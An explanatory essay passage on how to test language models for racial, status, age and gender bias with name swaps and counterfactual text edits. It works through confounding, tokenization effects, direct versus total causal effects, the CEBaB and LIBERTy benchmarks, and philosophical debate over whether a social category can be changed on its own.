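A test that swaps a higher-status white name for a lower-status Black one compares 60% with 52% and finds a gap of −8 percentage points. With all four cells, she can divide that gap into two steps, changing race first and then status:

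$$52 - 60 = (58 - 60) + (52 - 58) = -2 + (-6)$$

Race accounts for two of the eight points and status for six. Changing status first gives the same split, because in this example race lowers an applicant's score by two points at either level of status. A report that the model penalised Black applicants by eight points would have overstated the effect of race at a fixed status by a factor of four.

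Now suppose she can find no white-coded names that the model reads as lower status. She still has three of the four rates, so she can estimate the effect of race among higher-status names (−2) and the effect of status among Black-coded names (−6). But she cannot estimate the effect of race among lower-status names or the effect of status among white-coded names, because both depend on the missing rate (54%).

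She could fill the gap by assuming that lower status reduces the rate for white applicants by the same six points, which would make the missing rate 54%. But her three known rates would also be consistent with a missing rate of 60%. In that case, status would make no difference for white applicants, and the racial gap among lower-status applicants would be eight points. The assumption is also hard to defend in hiring, where Bertrand and Mullainathan found that the effect of a better résumé depended on the race the name suggested. The effect of status could easily depend on race too.

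If she compares only the usual two names, she can't tell what produced the −8. It could come entirely from race, entirely from status, or from a two-point advantage for Black applicants combined with a ten-point penalty for low status.

Some combinations of race and status may have no names to test. In Morla and colleagues' set, no white-coded name came out as lower status, either for the volunteers or for any of the models. For Qwen, no Black-coded name did either. A tester who wanted to separate race from status with this set would first have to find more names and check them on the model being tested. Even then, sorting names into two levels is crude. A "higher-status" Black-coded name might still seem slightly less privileged than a "higher-status" white-coded one, and the estimated effect of race would then include some of the effect of status.

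### From association to decision

The six points for status in this example are invented, and a model that associates a name with low status may not act on that association. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this with ten Chilean surnames strongly associated with the country's elite, ten common ones and ten rare ones. The rare surnames were a control, because elite surnames also tend to be unusual and a model might respond to their rarity alone.

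To measure how strongly models associate surnames with status, Abdullah X gave eight models only a person's surname and had them divide 100 points of probability among possible answers about the person's university or secondary school. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave the high-status answers 62 points more for elite surnames than for common ones. The difference was 54 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 6 for GPT-5.4 Nano, the lowest of the eight. Every model also favoured elite surnames over rare ones, so rarity does not explain the association.

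The same models then scored applications for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Otherwise identical applications appeared with an elite surname and with a common one. The elite surnames made almost no difference, moving Gemini's average score by 0.01 points and Claude's by 0.05. Before running the tests, Abdullah X had defined a negligible effect as one smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Five of the eight models met that standard. The estimates for two others were too imprecise to judge, and Llama 4 Maverick showed a slight preference for elite surnames, close to the limit.

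Models with stronger associations did not reliably show larger effects on decisions. The correlation was 0.20, but with only eight models, the true value could lie anywhere in a wide range. The individual results are more informative because Gemini and Claude had the strongest associations, yet their effects on decisions were demonstrably negligible.

This weakens the objection about class without removing it. To argue that a name swap failed to isolate race, a tester needs evidence that perceived class affects the decision, not only that the model associates the names with different classes. But the applications in this study presented four measures of merit in a fixed format, which may have left little room for a surname to affect the decision. Abdullah X also tried instructions without explicit weights for each measure, and again found no effect that survived correction. The study covered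 one country and one language, and a planned check of whether the results were stable over repeated runs was not run because the project had exceeded its budget. Chilean surnames are also a poor guide to how models treat names such as Lakisha, which signal both class and race.

Qwen 3.7 Max scored applications lower with a surname than without one, by 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones. A tester who compares a named application with an anonymous one may therefore be measuring the effect of including any name at all.

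### Common names and names in pieces

Language models, like human readers, can react to the class a name suggests, but they take in the name differently. A program called a tokenizer first divides the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model has learned a list of numbers to represent each token. Names that are common in the text used to build the vocabulary are more likely to get their own tokens. For example, a tokenizer may store "Emily" as one token but split "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee".

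A swap can replace a name that was very common in the model's training data with a rare one, or a single-token name with one that takes several tokens. Either change could affect the output, even though it has nothing to do with the applicant.

An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, tried to separate these influences from race and gender in three early language models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, in which the right answer does not depend on anyone's name. For each of 686 names, they recorded how often a model chose wrong answers containing particular words. When the person in the question was called Nichelle, for instance, the model chose 183 of the 5,457 wrong answers containing the word "violent". Together, the rates for different words formed a profile of each name.

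They then tested whether these profiles revealed which group a name belonged to. If the model treated two groups alike, a guess based on the profiles would be right about half the time. For BERT, the guesses were almost always right for most pairs of groups. The profiles separated Black women's names from white women's names even when every name was a single token, so race mattered apart from token count. Token count also mattered within the same race and gender, since the profiles separated one-token from three-token names among Black women's names.

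The results were weaker for RoBERTa and GPT-2. An and Rudinger also did not fully separate token count from name frequency, and names with more tokens are generally rarer. Their measure shows whether a model treats two groups of names differently, but not how large the difference is or which group the model favours.

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, studied newer models and many more names. They ran 497,583 first names through the tokenizers of 12 models and found only 4,052 that were a single token in all 12. They then looked at 7,469 fairly common names that were strongly associated with one race and one gender in Florida's voter records. Among white men's names, 64.8% were a single token in at least one of the 12 tokenizers, compared with 12.1% of Black women's names. The figures for names that were a single token in all 12 were 14.9% and 1.4%.

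White men's names could be shorter or more common, so Nayeem and Rafiei adjusted for both. They report odds ratios, where the odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds that a tokenizer stored a Black-associated name whole were 0.42 times those for a comparable white-associated name. If the white name had a 50% chance, the Black name would have about a 30% chance. Compared with white names, the ratio was 0.47 for Hispanic names and 1.55 for Asian and Pacific Islander names. The ratio for men's names compared with women's was 3.36.

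The adjustment for name frequency was based on the number of people in Florida with each name. But tokenizers reflect how often a name appears in text, and newspapers and books may mention men called William far more often than the number of living Williams would suggest. The remaining gaps between groups may therefore come partly from differences in who gets written about.

To find out whether token count matters inside a model, Nayeem and Rafiei built 200 pairs of names. One name in each pair was a single token in three models (Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-3B), and the other took two or three tokens in all of them. The names in a pair had the same race and gender associations and were similar in length and frequency. They used half the pairs to set up the measurement and the other half to test it. Each prompt described an applicant or patient and ended with the words "In one adjective,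 [NAME] seems". They then calculated

$$S(\text{name}) = \sum_a P(a \mid \text{name})\, w_a$$

where $P(a \mid \text{name})$ is the probability of adjective $a$ as the next word and $w_a$ is a weight for how favourable that adjective is. In the hiring prompts, "competent" has a weight of 2.92 and "lacking" has −3.13. Nayeem and Rafiei call the method NameTrace. Its main measurements come from a layer partway through the model, before the model has settled on its output.

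At that layer, single-token names scored higher on average for all four kinds of decision. The differences were 0.131 for fellowships, 0.072 for hiring, 0.059 for the urgency of a patient's condition (where words such as "worried" counted as positive) and 0.051 for loans. Moving 2.5 percentage points of probability from a neutral word to "competent" would raise the score by about as much as the hiring difference. Nearly all of that difference comes from Qwen, where it was 0.200, compared with 0.013 in Llama and 0.004 in Ministral.

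When Nayeem and Rafiei applied the same score to the models' final output, the difference for hiring reversed, to −0.100. In a wider set of eight models, seven gave the more favourable hiring adjectives to names split into several tokens. The difference for patients also reversed, the one for fellowships shrank to nearly nothing, and the one for loans stayed positive. Measurements taken partway through the model are therefore a poor guide to what it would write. If the reversed hiring result carried over to real decisions, it would tend to favour Black women's names over white men's. Morla and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, but neither study tested whether tokens explain it.

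Nayeem and Rafiei say they have not isolated tokenization as a cause. They could not observe how often each name occurred in the training data, and that frequency could affect both whether a name has its own token and what the model has learned about it. They also altered the models' internal representations of two candidates' names, pushing one towards qualities such as competence and the other away from them, and the models' choices shifted in the same direction. This shows that such changes can affect a decision, but not that splitting a name into several tokens causes them.

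Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, concluded instead that token count was irrelevant. They asked small open models which of two first names better fitted a sentence such as "_ is filling out taxes for 2025", and collected 300,000 answers. The names that models chose often had about the same number of tokens, on average, as the names they rarely chose. But all five models in their statistical analysis tended to prefer the more popular name.

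The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Bhetwal and colleagues took their names from the 500 most popular for each sex in the 1980s and the 2010s. Most of these names are common enough that their token counts probably vary little. Nayeem and Rafiei, in contrast, deliberately chose pairs that differed in token count. Bhetwal and colleagues also looked only at the final choice, and by then the effect in Nayeem and Rafiei's models had weakened or reversed for three of the four kinds of decision.

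Their evidence is also weaker on this point than on the others. They checked for an effect of token count in a graph of averages, saw no pattern, and left token count out of the analysis that adjusted for race, age, gender and popularity. Popular names tend to have fewer tokens, so a preference for popular names could have hidden a preference for names with more tokens. The models' strong preference for whichever name came first, at odds of between 2.5 and 22 to 1, would also make a small effect harder to see. The study is good evidence that token count does not dominate choices among common names, but it provides little evidence about rarer ones.

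A tester can at least count the tokens in each name. Nayeem and Rafiei recommend running every name through the tokenizer of the model under test, then either balancing the groups or reporting results separately for whole and split names. But of the 879 Black women's names in their sample of common names, only about 12 are single tokens in all 12 tokenizers, compared with more than 200 white men's names. A tester who wants one list for many models, and also wants the names within each race to vary in perceived status, could easily have no names for some combination of race and status.

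## What should change along with the factor

A name swap leaves the rest of the résumé unchanged. But an applicant who had belonged to a different group might have gone to a different school, held different jobs and written a different résumé. A tester must therefore decide whether to change only the target factor or also whatever would have changed as a result. This choice can reverse the sign of the measured effect. Age is the clearest example, because people need time to gain experience.

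### Age and experience

Suppose a model scores applicants by a simple rule, with age and experience in years:

$$\text{score} = 50 + \text{experience} - 0.2 \times \text{age}$$

Suppose also that everyone starts work at 25 and never stops, so experience = age − 25. A 60-year-old then has 35 years of experience and scores 50 + 35 − 12 = 73. The tester wants to know what this applicant would have scored at 30.

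If she changes the age to 30 and leaves the experience at 35 years, the score rises to 50 + 35 − 6 = 79. If she also cuts the experience to the five years that a 30-year-old would have, it falls to 50 + 5 − 6 = 49. Being younger therefore raises the score by six points in the first test and lowers it by 24 in the second, and both results are correct. The model gives younger applicants slightly higher scores than older ones with equal experience, but it also adds points for experience, which younger applicants have less of.

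The six points are the direct effect of age, which is its effect with its consequences held fixed. The −24 is the total effect, which lets the consequences follow. Write $Y(a,m)$ for the score at age $a$ with $m$ years of experience, and $M(a)$ for the experience that the applicant would have at age $a$. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(30, M(60)) - Y(60, M(60)) = 79 - 73 = 6$$

$$\text{total effect} = Y(30, M(30)) - Y(60, M(60)) = 49 - 73 = -24$$

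The difference between them comes from the lost experience. A 60-year-old with only five years of experience would score 43, so the indirect effect of age, through experience, is 43 − 73 = −30.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here only because a year of experience is worth the same at every age. Suppose instead that the model gives applicants over 40 half a point for each year of experience. The 60-year-old now scores 55.5. Changing only the age to 30 adds 23.5 points if both versions of the résumé show 35 years of experience, but only 8.5 if both show five. The direct and indirect effects are now 23.5 and −15, which add up to 8.5, while the total effect is −6.5. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), a survey of work by one of the founders of this field, notes that researchers define a direct effect in several ways, which differ over what it means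 for the other cause to have "remained unchanged". A tester who reports a direct effect should therefore state the level at which she held the other factors.

Two kinds of edited text correspond to these effects. A minimal edit changes the wording for the target factor and leaves the rest of the text alone, so it aims at the direct effect. A structural counterfactual also updates everything that depends causally on the changed factor, so it aims at the total effect. (The minimal edit in this example describes a 30-year-old with 35 years of experience, who could not exist, and the model may react to that too.)

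### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, built a definition of fair treatment on the version in which consequences follow. They call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Let $a$ be the person's value of the protected attribute, such as race, $x$ the person's other recorded features, and $\hat{Y}$ the algorithm's decision. $U$ stands for background conditions that none of the recorded features cause. The decision is counterfactually fair if

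$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{a'}(U) = y \mid x, a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{a}(U) = y \mid x, a)$$

for every possible decision $y$ and every other value $a'$ of the attribute. The subscript $a'$ means that the analyst sets the attribute to $a'$ in a structural causal model and recomputes whatever depends on it. Both sides are conditional on the person's real features, because the question is about that particular person.

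Computing such a counterfactual takes three steps, which Kusner and colleagues adopt from Pearl. The analyst infers the background conditions from the facts (abduction), sets the factor to its new value (action), and recomputes what depends on it (prediction). Suppose people start work at different ages, so experience = age − 25 + $U$, and a 60-year-old applicant has 38 years of experience. The analyst infers that $U$ is 3, which means the applicant started work at 22. She sets the age to 30, keeps $U$ at 3, and gets eight years of experience. Under the original scoring rule, the score falls from 76 to 52. Without the abduction step, she would have given the applicant only five years of experience. The definition compares probabilities because the facts often do not determine $U$ exactly.

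Descriptions of this definition can make it sound like a minimal edit. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, explains it as changing only the protected attribute, with "everything else remaining equal". *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) specifies more precisely that only things that do not depend causally on the attribute are held equal, so anything that does depend on it can change.

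A name swap in a fixed résumé holds those consequences fixed, so it answers a different question. A scoring rule can pass either test and fail the other:

| Rule | Age 60, 35 years' experience | Age 30, 35 years' experience | Age 30, 5 years' experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 + experience | 85 | 85 | 55 |
| 50 + experience − age | 25 | 55 | 25 |

The rule that ignores age gives the same score when only the age changes, but it is not counterfactually fair, because a younger applicant would have had less experience. The rule that subtracts age is counterfactually fair, because it compares each applicant's experience with what is normal at that age. A tester who changed only the age would find a difference of 30 points under this second rule and might report age discrimination.

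Kusner and colleagues give a similar example about car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that used the car's colour and ignored race would overcharge the group. If it used both, it could allow for the group's preference for red cars, and Kusner and colleagues show that in a linear model this amounts to pricing by aggressiveness itself. But changing only the race on an application for a red car would then change the price.

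The résumé experiments with Emily and Lakisha tested whether employers treated identical credentials differently. They could not show whether discrimination earlier in life had affected real applicants' credentials. Counterfactual fairness includes that earlier history but requires a causal model of it. *CasualSynth* (2026), a method for generating synthetic data, warns that different causal maps can fit the same data yet predict different effects from an intervention. The method's counterfactuals therefore hold under the map the analyst chose, which may be wrong.

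Minimal edits have a large practical advantage. There are no agreed equations for how an applicant's sex affects a career, and some philosophers deny that sex or race has separable consequences at all. A tester who changes only the signal of sex or race doesn't need to settle either matter, but she also learns nothing about those consequences.

### Minimal edits as the reference

Researchers have also used edited texts to grade methods for explaining models. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and asked crowdworkers to change what a review said about the food, service, ambiance or noise while keeping everything else constant. For example, a review that praised the lobster and complained about a rude waiter might be edited to keep the praise but describe the waiter as friendly. The resulting collection has 15,089 texts, including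 the originals.

Abraham and colleagues ran models that predict star ratings on both versions of each review and treated the difference in predicted ratings as the true effect of the change. They then tested how closely each explanation method could predict that effect. Most methods did no better than a simple baseline that replaced the edited review with another customer's review that had the required combination of good and bad aspects.

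Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, had language models write the edited texts. Their prompts named the factor to change and the confounding factors to hold fixed. They noted that a tester who wants the direct effect should also fix the mediators, the factors through which the target factor has its indirect effects. As an alternative to generating edits, they used matching, which searches existing texts for one that already has the new value of the target factor and otherwise resembles the original.

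On an error scale where 0 is perfect, edits written by language models scored between 0.28 and 0.32, averaged over five models, while the best matching method scored 0.52. This seems to support generated edits strongly, but in a setting where direct and total effects hardly differ, because no aspect of a restaurant (such as its service) affects another (such as its food) in CEBaB's causal map.

### A benchmark in which consequences follow

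The *LIBERTy* benchmark, released in January 2026, has such chains. It uses a structural causal model for each of three kinds of text: personal statements by job applicants, interviews with nurses about their work, and patients' descriptions of their symptoms. For job applicants, race, gender and age affect education. Age and education affect work experience, and these factors in turn affect socioeconomic status, volunteering and professional certificates. The applicant's quality depends on education, experience, volunteering and certificates, so age affects quality only through other factors.

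Each equation also includes a random term for individual differences. To create an applicant, the researchers draw these terms, calculate all the factors and have GPT-4o write a statement from the factors, a narrative template and a short invented biography. To create the counterfactual, they set one factor to a new value, recalculate what depends on it and have GPT-4o write the statement again, keeping the random terms, template and biography the same. They also turn off the randomness in GPT-4o's word choice so that it can't cause differences between the two texts.

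A calculation with their equations shows how much else can change with age. With every random term set to its average, a white woman in the oldest age group (45 to 55) has a master's degree, 11 to 25 years of experience, a certificate and a record of volunteering, and the model of the world rates her "recommended". A minimal edit would change only her age, but moving her to the youngest group (24 to 32) in the model also leaves her with a bachelor's degree, two to five years of experience, no certificate and no volunteering, and her rating falls to "not recommended".

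The researchers used these pairs to grade eight explanation methods on five models. One method has Gemini 1.5 Pro write the edited text. Five match texts by predicted factor values, by general similarity, or by similarity as measured by a model trained on the same prediction task. LEACE erases a factor from a model's internal representation. The eighth, ConceptShap, is missing from the table because it only ranks factors by overall importance, and the table gives average results for individual texts. The ordering score measures how often a method correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect.

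| Method | Error (0 is perfect) | Ordering (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Edits written by Gemini | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Matching on general text similarity (two methods) | 0.49–0.51 | 0.64–0.65 |
| Matching on predicted factors (two methods) | 0.44–0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching with a task-trained model | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| LEACE (symptom texts and three models only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Edits by a language model outperformed every matching method on CEBaB but did worse than all five on LIBERTy. LIBERTy attributes this to the reference texts. People wrote CEBaB's references by making small edits to short reviews, and language models edit in much the same way, so a high score on CEBaB shows that a model edits as people do. LIBERTy's references include every consequence of the change that the causal model specifies, while Gemini's edits reflect its own predictions of those consequences.

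This explanation is plausible, but the comparison also put Gemini at a disadvantage. The prompt listed the factors the edit might change but not the size of the changes, and nothing in an applicant's statement shows that she would have had no master's degree if she were 20 years younger. The matching methods, by contrast, could search texts produced by the same equations. The result shows that a language model cannot infer the rules of an invented world, which is a weaker finding than that it writes bad counterfactuals.

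The best matching method had a further advantage because it measures similarity with a version of DeBERTa trained to predict the same labels, and one of the five models to be explained is a DeBERTa trained on that task. The matching method's error was 0.16 for that model and 0.48 for GPT-4o. For explaining how GPT-4o screens job applicants, the case closest to the tests in the earlier sections, Gemini's edits had the lowest error of any method, at 0.43 compared with 0.50. They still had the worst ordering score, at 0.60 compared with 0.65 for the best matching method.

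LIBERTy also tested four prompts for Gemini on the job-applicant texts, using three of the models. It describes the prompt that fixed confounders and let mediators vary as the best, and uses it for the main results. But another prompt, "Fix All", had a lower error (0.54 compared with 0.57) and a better ordering score. Despite its name, "Fix All" stated that causally linked factors "may require adjustments", so the experiment did not properly compare holding the consequences fixed with letting them follow. Using "Fix All" instead would not have closed the gap with the best matching method, which had an average error of about 0.28 on the same texts and models.

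The reference texts are not perfectly controlled either. In one published pair, the only factor changed is the applicant's socioeconomic status, from low to medium, yet the rewritten statement also credits her with leading teams and raising a client's brand visibility, which the original did not mention. LIBERTy treats GPT-4o as part of the causal process, so such additions count as effects of status by definition, but a tester who wanted to know whether a model uses status would call them off-target changes.

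LIBERTy also uses its pairs to measure how strongly each model reacts to a factor. GPT-4o's prediction moved by 0.36 on average when an applicant's age changed and by 0.21 when gender changed, compared with 0.73 for work experience. (The measure adds up the changes in the probabilities of the three possible ratings.) The researchers suggest that training after the initial phase made models such as GPT-4o less sensitive to demographic factors. That may be right, but these are total effects, and in the worked example a direct effect of +6 partly cancelled an indirect effect of −30. A small total effect of age could similarly combine a preference for youth with a penalty for inexperience, so it does not show that age itself has no effect on GPT-4o's predictions.

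### Which effect bears on a cited reason

Suppose the model in the worked example rejects a 30-year-old applicant who has five years of experience and scores 49. The model cites limited experience, but the tester suspects that it also used the applicant's age.

If she changes the age to 60 and lets the experience rise to 35 years, the score becomes 73. This barely tests the explanation, because a model that used only experience would also have raised the score. If she changes the age to 60 and keeps the experience at five years, the score falls from 49 to 43. With experience fixed, only a separate use of age can explain the difference. A 60-year-old with five years of relevant experience is unusual but possible, after a career change, for instance. If she raises the experience to 35 years and leaves the age at 30, the score rises to 79, so experience, the cited factor, did matter. The explanation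 was true but left out age, which had slightly helped the applicant.

To test whether a model used a factor without citing it, the tester needs to measure that factor's direct effect while holding the cited factors fixed. If she is testing age and lets education, which the model also did not cite, change with it, a different decision still shows that the explanation left something out, but not whether the missing reason was age or education.

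The total effect matters when the question is about what happens to people. An employer might want to know whether a screening tool will reject more young applicants, whatever the reason. Confusing the two effects can also make a model look wrong when it isn't. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) examines language models as substitutes for survey respondents. The researchers changed a simulated person's gender, job role or education, kept the rest of the profile fixed, and compared the shift in answers with the difference between the corresponding groups among 263 real people. Real managers may also differ from other staff in age and pay, and any such differences affect the gap between the human groups. A model that imitated every individual perfectly could therefore show a shift smaller than that gap.

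Some studies of language models use "total effect" differently, because the intermediate steps they study are inside the model. *Thought Branches* (2025) compared a model's decisions on the same résumés for Black women and white men, and estimated how much of the difference passed through the sentences in the model's written reasoning. Averaged over eight résumés, the sentences accounted for 77.5% of what the study calls the total effect. Because the study kept the résumés fixed, its total effect leaves out any influence of race or sex on a person's career, and corresponds to what this section calls a direct effect. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) uses the same vocabulary for effects that pass through a model's layers.

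Its result suggests that a name can affect a decision by changing the considerations a model raises about identical qualifications. The estimate comes from a regression on which kinds of sentence appeared, so it does not prove that the sentences caused the decisions, and the link was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. A model might sincerely cite experience and still judge the same experience more generously under one name than another, as Claude Sonnet 4 may have done when it called Tamika Williams's skills transferable. The tester should therefore hold fixed the experience listed on the résumé, but not the model's assessment of it, because a biased assessment is one of the things she is trying to detect.

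## Whether a social category can be changed on its own

Whether testers hold the consequences of race fixed or let them change with race, they assume that race is separate from its consequences. Some philosophers and social scientists reject that assumption. They think much of what a causal map shows as an effect of race or sex is part of what race or sex is. If they are right, nobody can change the category and leave everything else alone, even in imagination, and a name swap cannot measure the effect of race on its own.

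The assumption that a social category can be changed on its own also appears in law. Judea Pearl supports his causal theory of discrimination with a ruling in an American employment case, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, according to an essay in Phenomenal World (2019). The question under the ruling is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes the comparison as one in which "their race and only their race" differs. The dispute is over whether such a comparison makes sense.

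### Causes and manipulation

The statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Holland coined the slogan "no causation without manipulation" for the view that something counts as a cause only if an experimenter could change it. Race and sex seem to fail that test. Holland argued in 1986 that an attribute cannot be a cause in an experiment, because changing it would turn the subject into a different subject (quoted in Kohler-Hausmann 2019, *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*). On this view, a patient remains the same patient with or without a drug, but an applicant with a different race would be a different applicant. The claim that race caused a rejection would then mean only that race and rejection are correlated.

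Clark and Madelyn Glymour took the opposite view in a 2014 commentary titled *Race and Sex Are Causes*. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) cite them among writers who see no principled reason to limit causes to what people can actually manipulate. Pearl took the same position on obesity.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, thinks it matters whether race can vary independently of a person's other properties, not whether someone would remain the same person if their race changed. A randomised trial can isolate a drug's effect only because the drug can vary while the two groups stay otherwise alike on average. If changing someone's social category changed everything about them, nobody could distinguish an effect of the category from an association with it.

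A manipulation can also make sense and still be the wrong one for the question. Weinberger cites an imaginary experiment by the philosopher Alexandre Marcellesi that alters a fetus's genes to change the future child's race, understood biologically. A rejected job applicant who wants to know how the employer treated her could not learn this from the experiment, because the resulting person would have led a different life and might never have applied for the job.

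Holland's objection is easy to answer when the subject of the experiment is a language model, because the model stays the same and the invented applicant has no identity outside the text that the edit could destroy. The tester still has to meet Weinberger's condition by showing that the edit changed the applicant's race independently of everything else the text conveys.

### Royals and their capes

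Kohler-Hausmann accepts that disguises and invented résumés get around the practical difficulty of changing someone's race. Her title refers to one such disguise, in a 1984 comedy sketch where Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up to see how New York treats a white man. But these methods change only the signs of race, and she argues that calling the result "the effect of race" reduces race to those signs.

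Treating race as something that can be changed on its own would be a mistake if race is socially constructed, as most academics and judges say they believe. On this view, slavery, segregation, immigration law and unequal access to jobs produced today's racial categories. Skin colour and certain names identify a person's race only because of that history.

Kohler-Hausmann imagines an island whose people are either Royals or non-Royals. Royals wear purple capes, carry sticks, and have the best jobs and most of the wealth. When a Royal approaches, non-Royals step off the sidewalk. A visiting anthropologist might ask whether they would have stayed on it if the person had lacked a cape and stick and nothing else had been different. Kohler-Hausmann replies that much else would have been different, because the islanders would no longer have seen a Royal. The anthropologist has to know what being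 a Royal means there to recognise stepping aside as debasement rather than a way of sharing a narrow sidewalk.

An account of this kind is a constitutive explanation, which relies on one thing being part of what another is, rather than an effect of it. Being struck by a spoon causes a wine glass to break, but the glass's molecular structure doesn't cause its fragility in the same way, because the fragility consists of that structure. Similarly, when a white driver says she escaped a speeding ticket because she is white, Kohler-Hausmann takes her to be referring to a presumption of innocence that is part of what being white means in America.

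Kohler-Hausmann adds that "discrimination" is a thick ethical concept, the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for a word used to both describe and judge, such as "chivalry". Establishing discrimination therefore requires both evidence that two groups are treated differently and a view of how they ought to be treated, given what the groups are.

### The argument from modularity

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this objection to causal diagrams, using a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Within departments, however, it admitted women at about the same rate as men, and sometimes at a slightly higher rate. Women had applied more often than men to departments with fewer places per applicant.

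Two imaginary departments can reproduce these totals. Suppose one admits 60% of its applicants and the other 20%, regardless of sex, and that 60% of men but only 37.5% of women apply to the easier one. The overall admission rates are then

$$0.6(0.6) + 0.4(0.2) = 0.44 \quad\text{for men}$$

$$0.375(0.6) + 0.625(0.2) = 0.35 \quad\text{for women}$$

Pearl's diagram of the case has a direct arrow from sex to admission and a second path through choice of department. He proposes treating the direct effect as intentional discrimination. In the imaginary version, that effect is zero, and the nine-point gap comes entirely from where people applied.

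To separate the two paths, the analyst needs modularity, the assumption that one causal mechanism can be altered while the others stay as they are. Write $S$ for sex, $D$ for department and $A$ for admission. The diagram stands for two equations:

$$D = f(S), \qquad A = g(S, D)$$

To find the direct effect in mathematics, the analyst sets $D$ to mathematics for everyone and compares $g(\text{female}, \text{maths})$ with $g(\text{male}, \text{maths})$. This works only if overriding $f$ does not change $g$.

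Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that it would. They call math "a male-y thing". More men than women apply to study it and people associate it with men, and both facts are part of what it means to be a man or a woman in this society. If women applied in equal numbers, "female" would not mean quite the same thing on an application, and a committee might respond to it differently, so $g$ could change along with $f$.

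Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex to religion. A diagram might show "Catholic" as one cause and a belief in papal infallibility as a separate one. Taken literally, modularity would imply that Catholics could all replace Sunday Mass with a Saturday service at a temple while Catholicism stayed otherwise the same. They think this misunderstands the category, because Catholicism is constituted by its beliefs and practices.

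To show that sex is a category of the same kind, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask why sex discrimination is a special kind of wrong. Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is unfair, but it has nothing to do with those people's standing in society, because attached earlobes have no social meaning. If schools steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, and others came to expect less of them, rejecting them would become discrimination in the serious sense. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann infer that the category of sex must include such patterns of treatment. Without them, sex would be like earlobe shape, and acting on it would not be what makes sex discrimination wrong.

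That inference goes too far. The earlobe example shows that acting on a trait is a distinctive kind of wrong only if the trait has social consequences, but not that those consequences are part of the trait. Similarly, smoking needs health warnings because it is harmful, but lung cancer is an effect of smoking, not part of it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would need a further argument to show that choice of department in particular is part of sex. They are careful about this with religion, claiming only that papal infallibility cannot vary separately *if* it is part of Catholicism.

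They also distinguish between changing an individual and changing a society. They accept that an experimenter could easily tell a decision-maker that one candidate is a Catholic who rejects papal infallibility and observe the decision. But they reject the further claim that this would measure the effect of Catholicism with the Pope removed from it. Similarly, the problem with $g$ arises if everyone's choice of department changes, but not if only one applicant's form changes.

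When a tester changes "male" to "female" on a single application to a mathematics department, the model is the same in both runs. Both words keep whatever associations the model has learned, so its version of $g$ stays fixed. The result includes the effect of any association between mathematics and men, so the tester should not describe it as a response to a bare biological trait. But most testers want to know how the model treats women, so the measurement should include those associations.

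### Which theory of race, and which Greg?

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask researchers to say what they think race is before they imagine changing it. Their example is the claim that an applicant, Nora, would have been admitted had she not been Latina. If races are biological kinds, the claim makes sense, but they consider that theory scientifically outdated. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. If races are social constructions, they argue, we keep the concept to fight injustice, and race "arguably" cannot vary separately from that purpose. They conclude that the biological theory may be the only one that fits counterfactual tests.

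Kasirzadeh and Smart's case against the constructivist option is weak. A constructivist can suppose that other people had placed Nora in a different social category and ask what would have followed, without appealing to biology. Kasirzadeh and Smart also describe counterfactual fairness as if it called for a minimal edit. Kusner and colleagues suggested experimenting on one aspect of race, such as how others perceive it, but Kasirzadeh and Smart object that people disagree about what they are perceiving.

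They are on firmer ground about similarity. Whether the claim about Nora is true depends on which imagined Nora counts as most like the real one, and no data can settle that. Jessica, in *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML*, a blog post, quotes an example from Lily Hu. Jamal is a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at a predominantly Black high school. His white counterpart, Greg, might attend the same school and have the same average. But he might instead have a 3.9, to allow for the gap between Black and white students at that school, or a 3.82 at a mostly white school nearby, to allow for the national gap. An employer could treat Jamal the same as one of these Gregs and worse than another. (A reader commented that neither of the real schools Hu names has the racial make-up she gives it, but the problem doesn't depend on that.)

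Some methods divide the effects of race into fair and unfair ones and count only the unfair ones. A second essay in Phenomenal World points out that these methods still change race at the top of the causal diagram and trace the effects down, so the analyst still has to decide what the counterfactual person is like. *Caused by Race or Caused by Racism?*, a workshop paper, warns that different ways of imagining the counterfactual lead to systematically different results. One of its examples is assimilation, in which racism pushes people to become more like the white majority.

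Kasirzadeh and Smart end with a list of questions for researchers to answer before running such a test. One is what justifies keeping nearly everything about a person fixed except their race. A tester who edits a prompt answers that question whenever she chooses which words to leave unchanged.

### What an experiment changes instead

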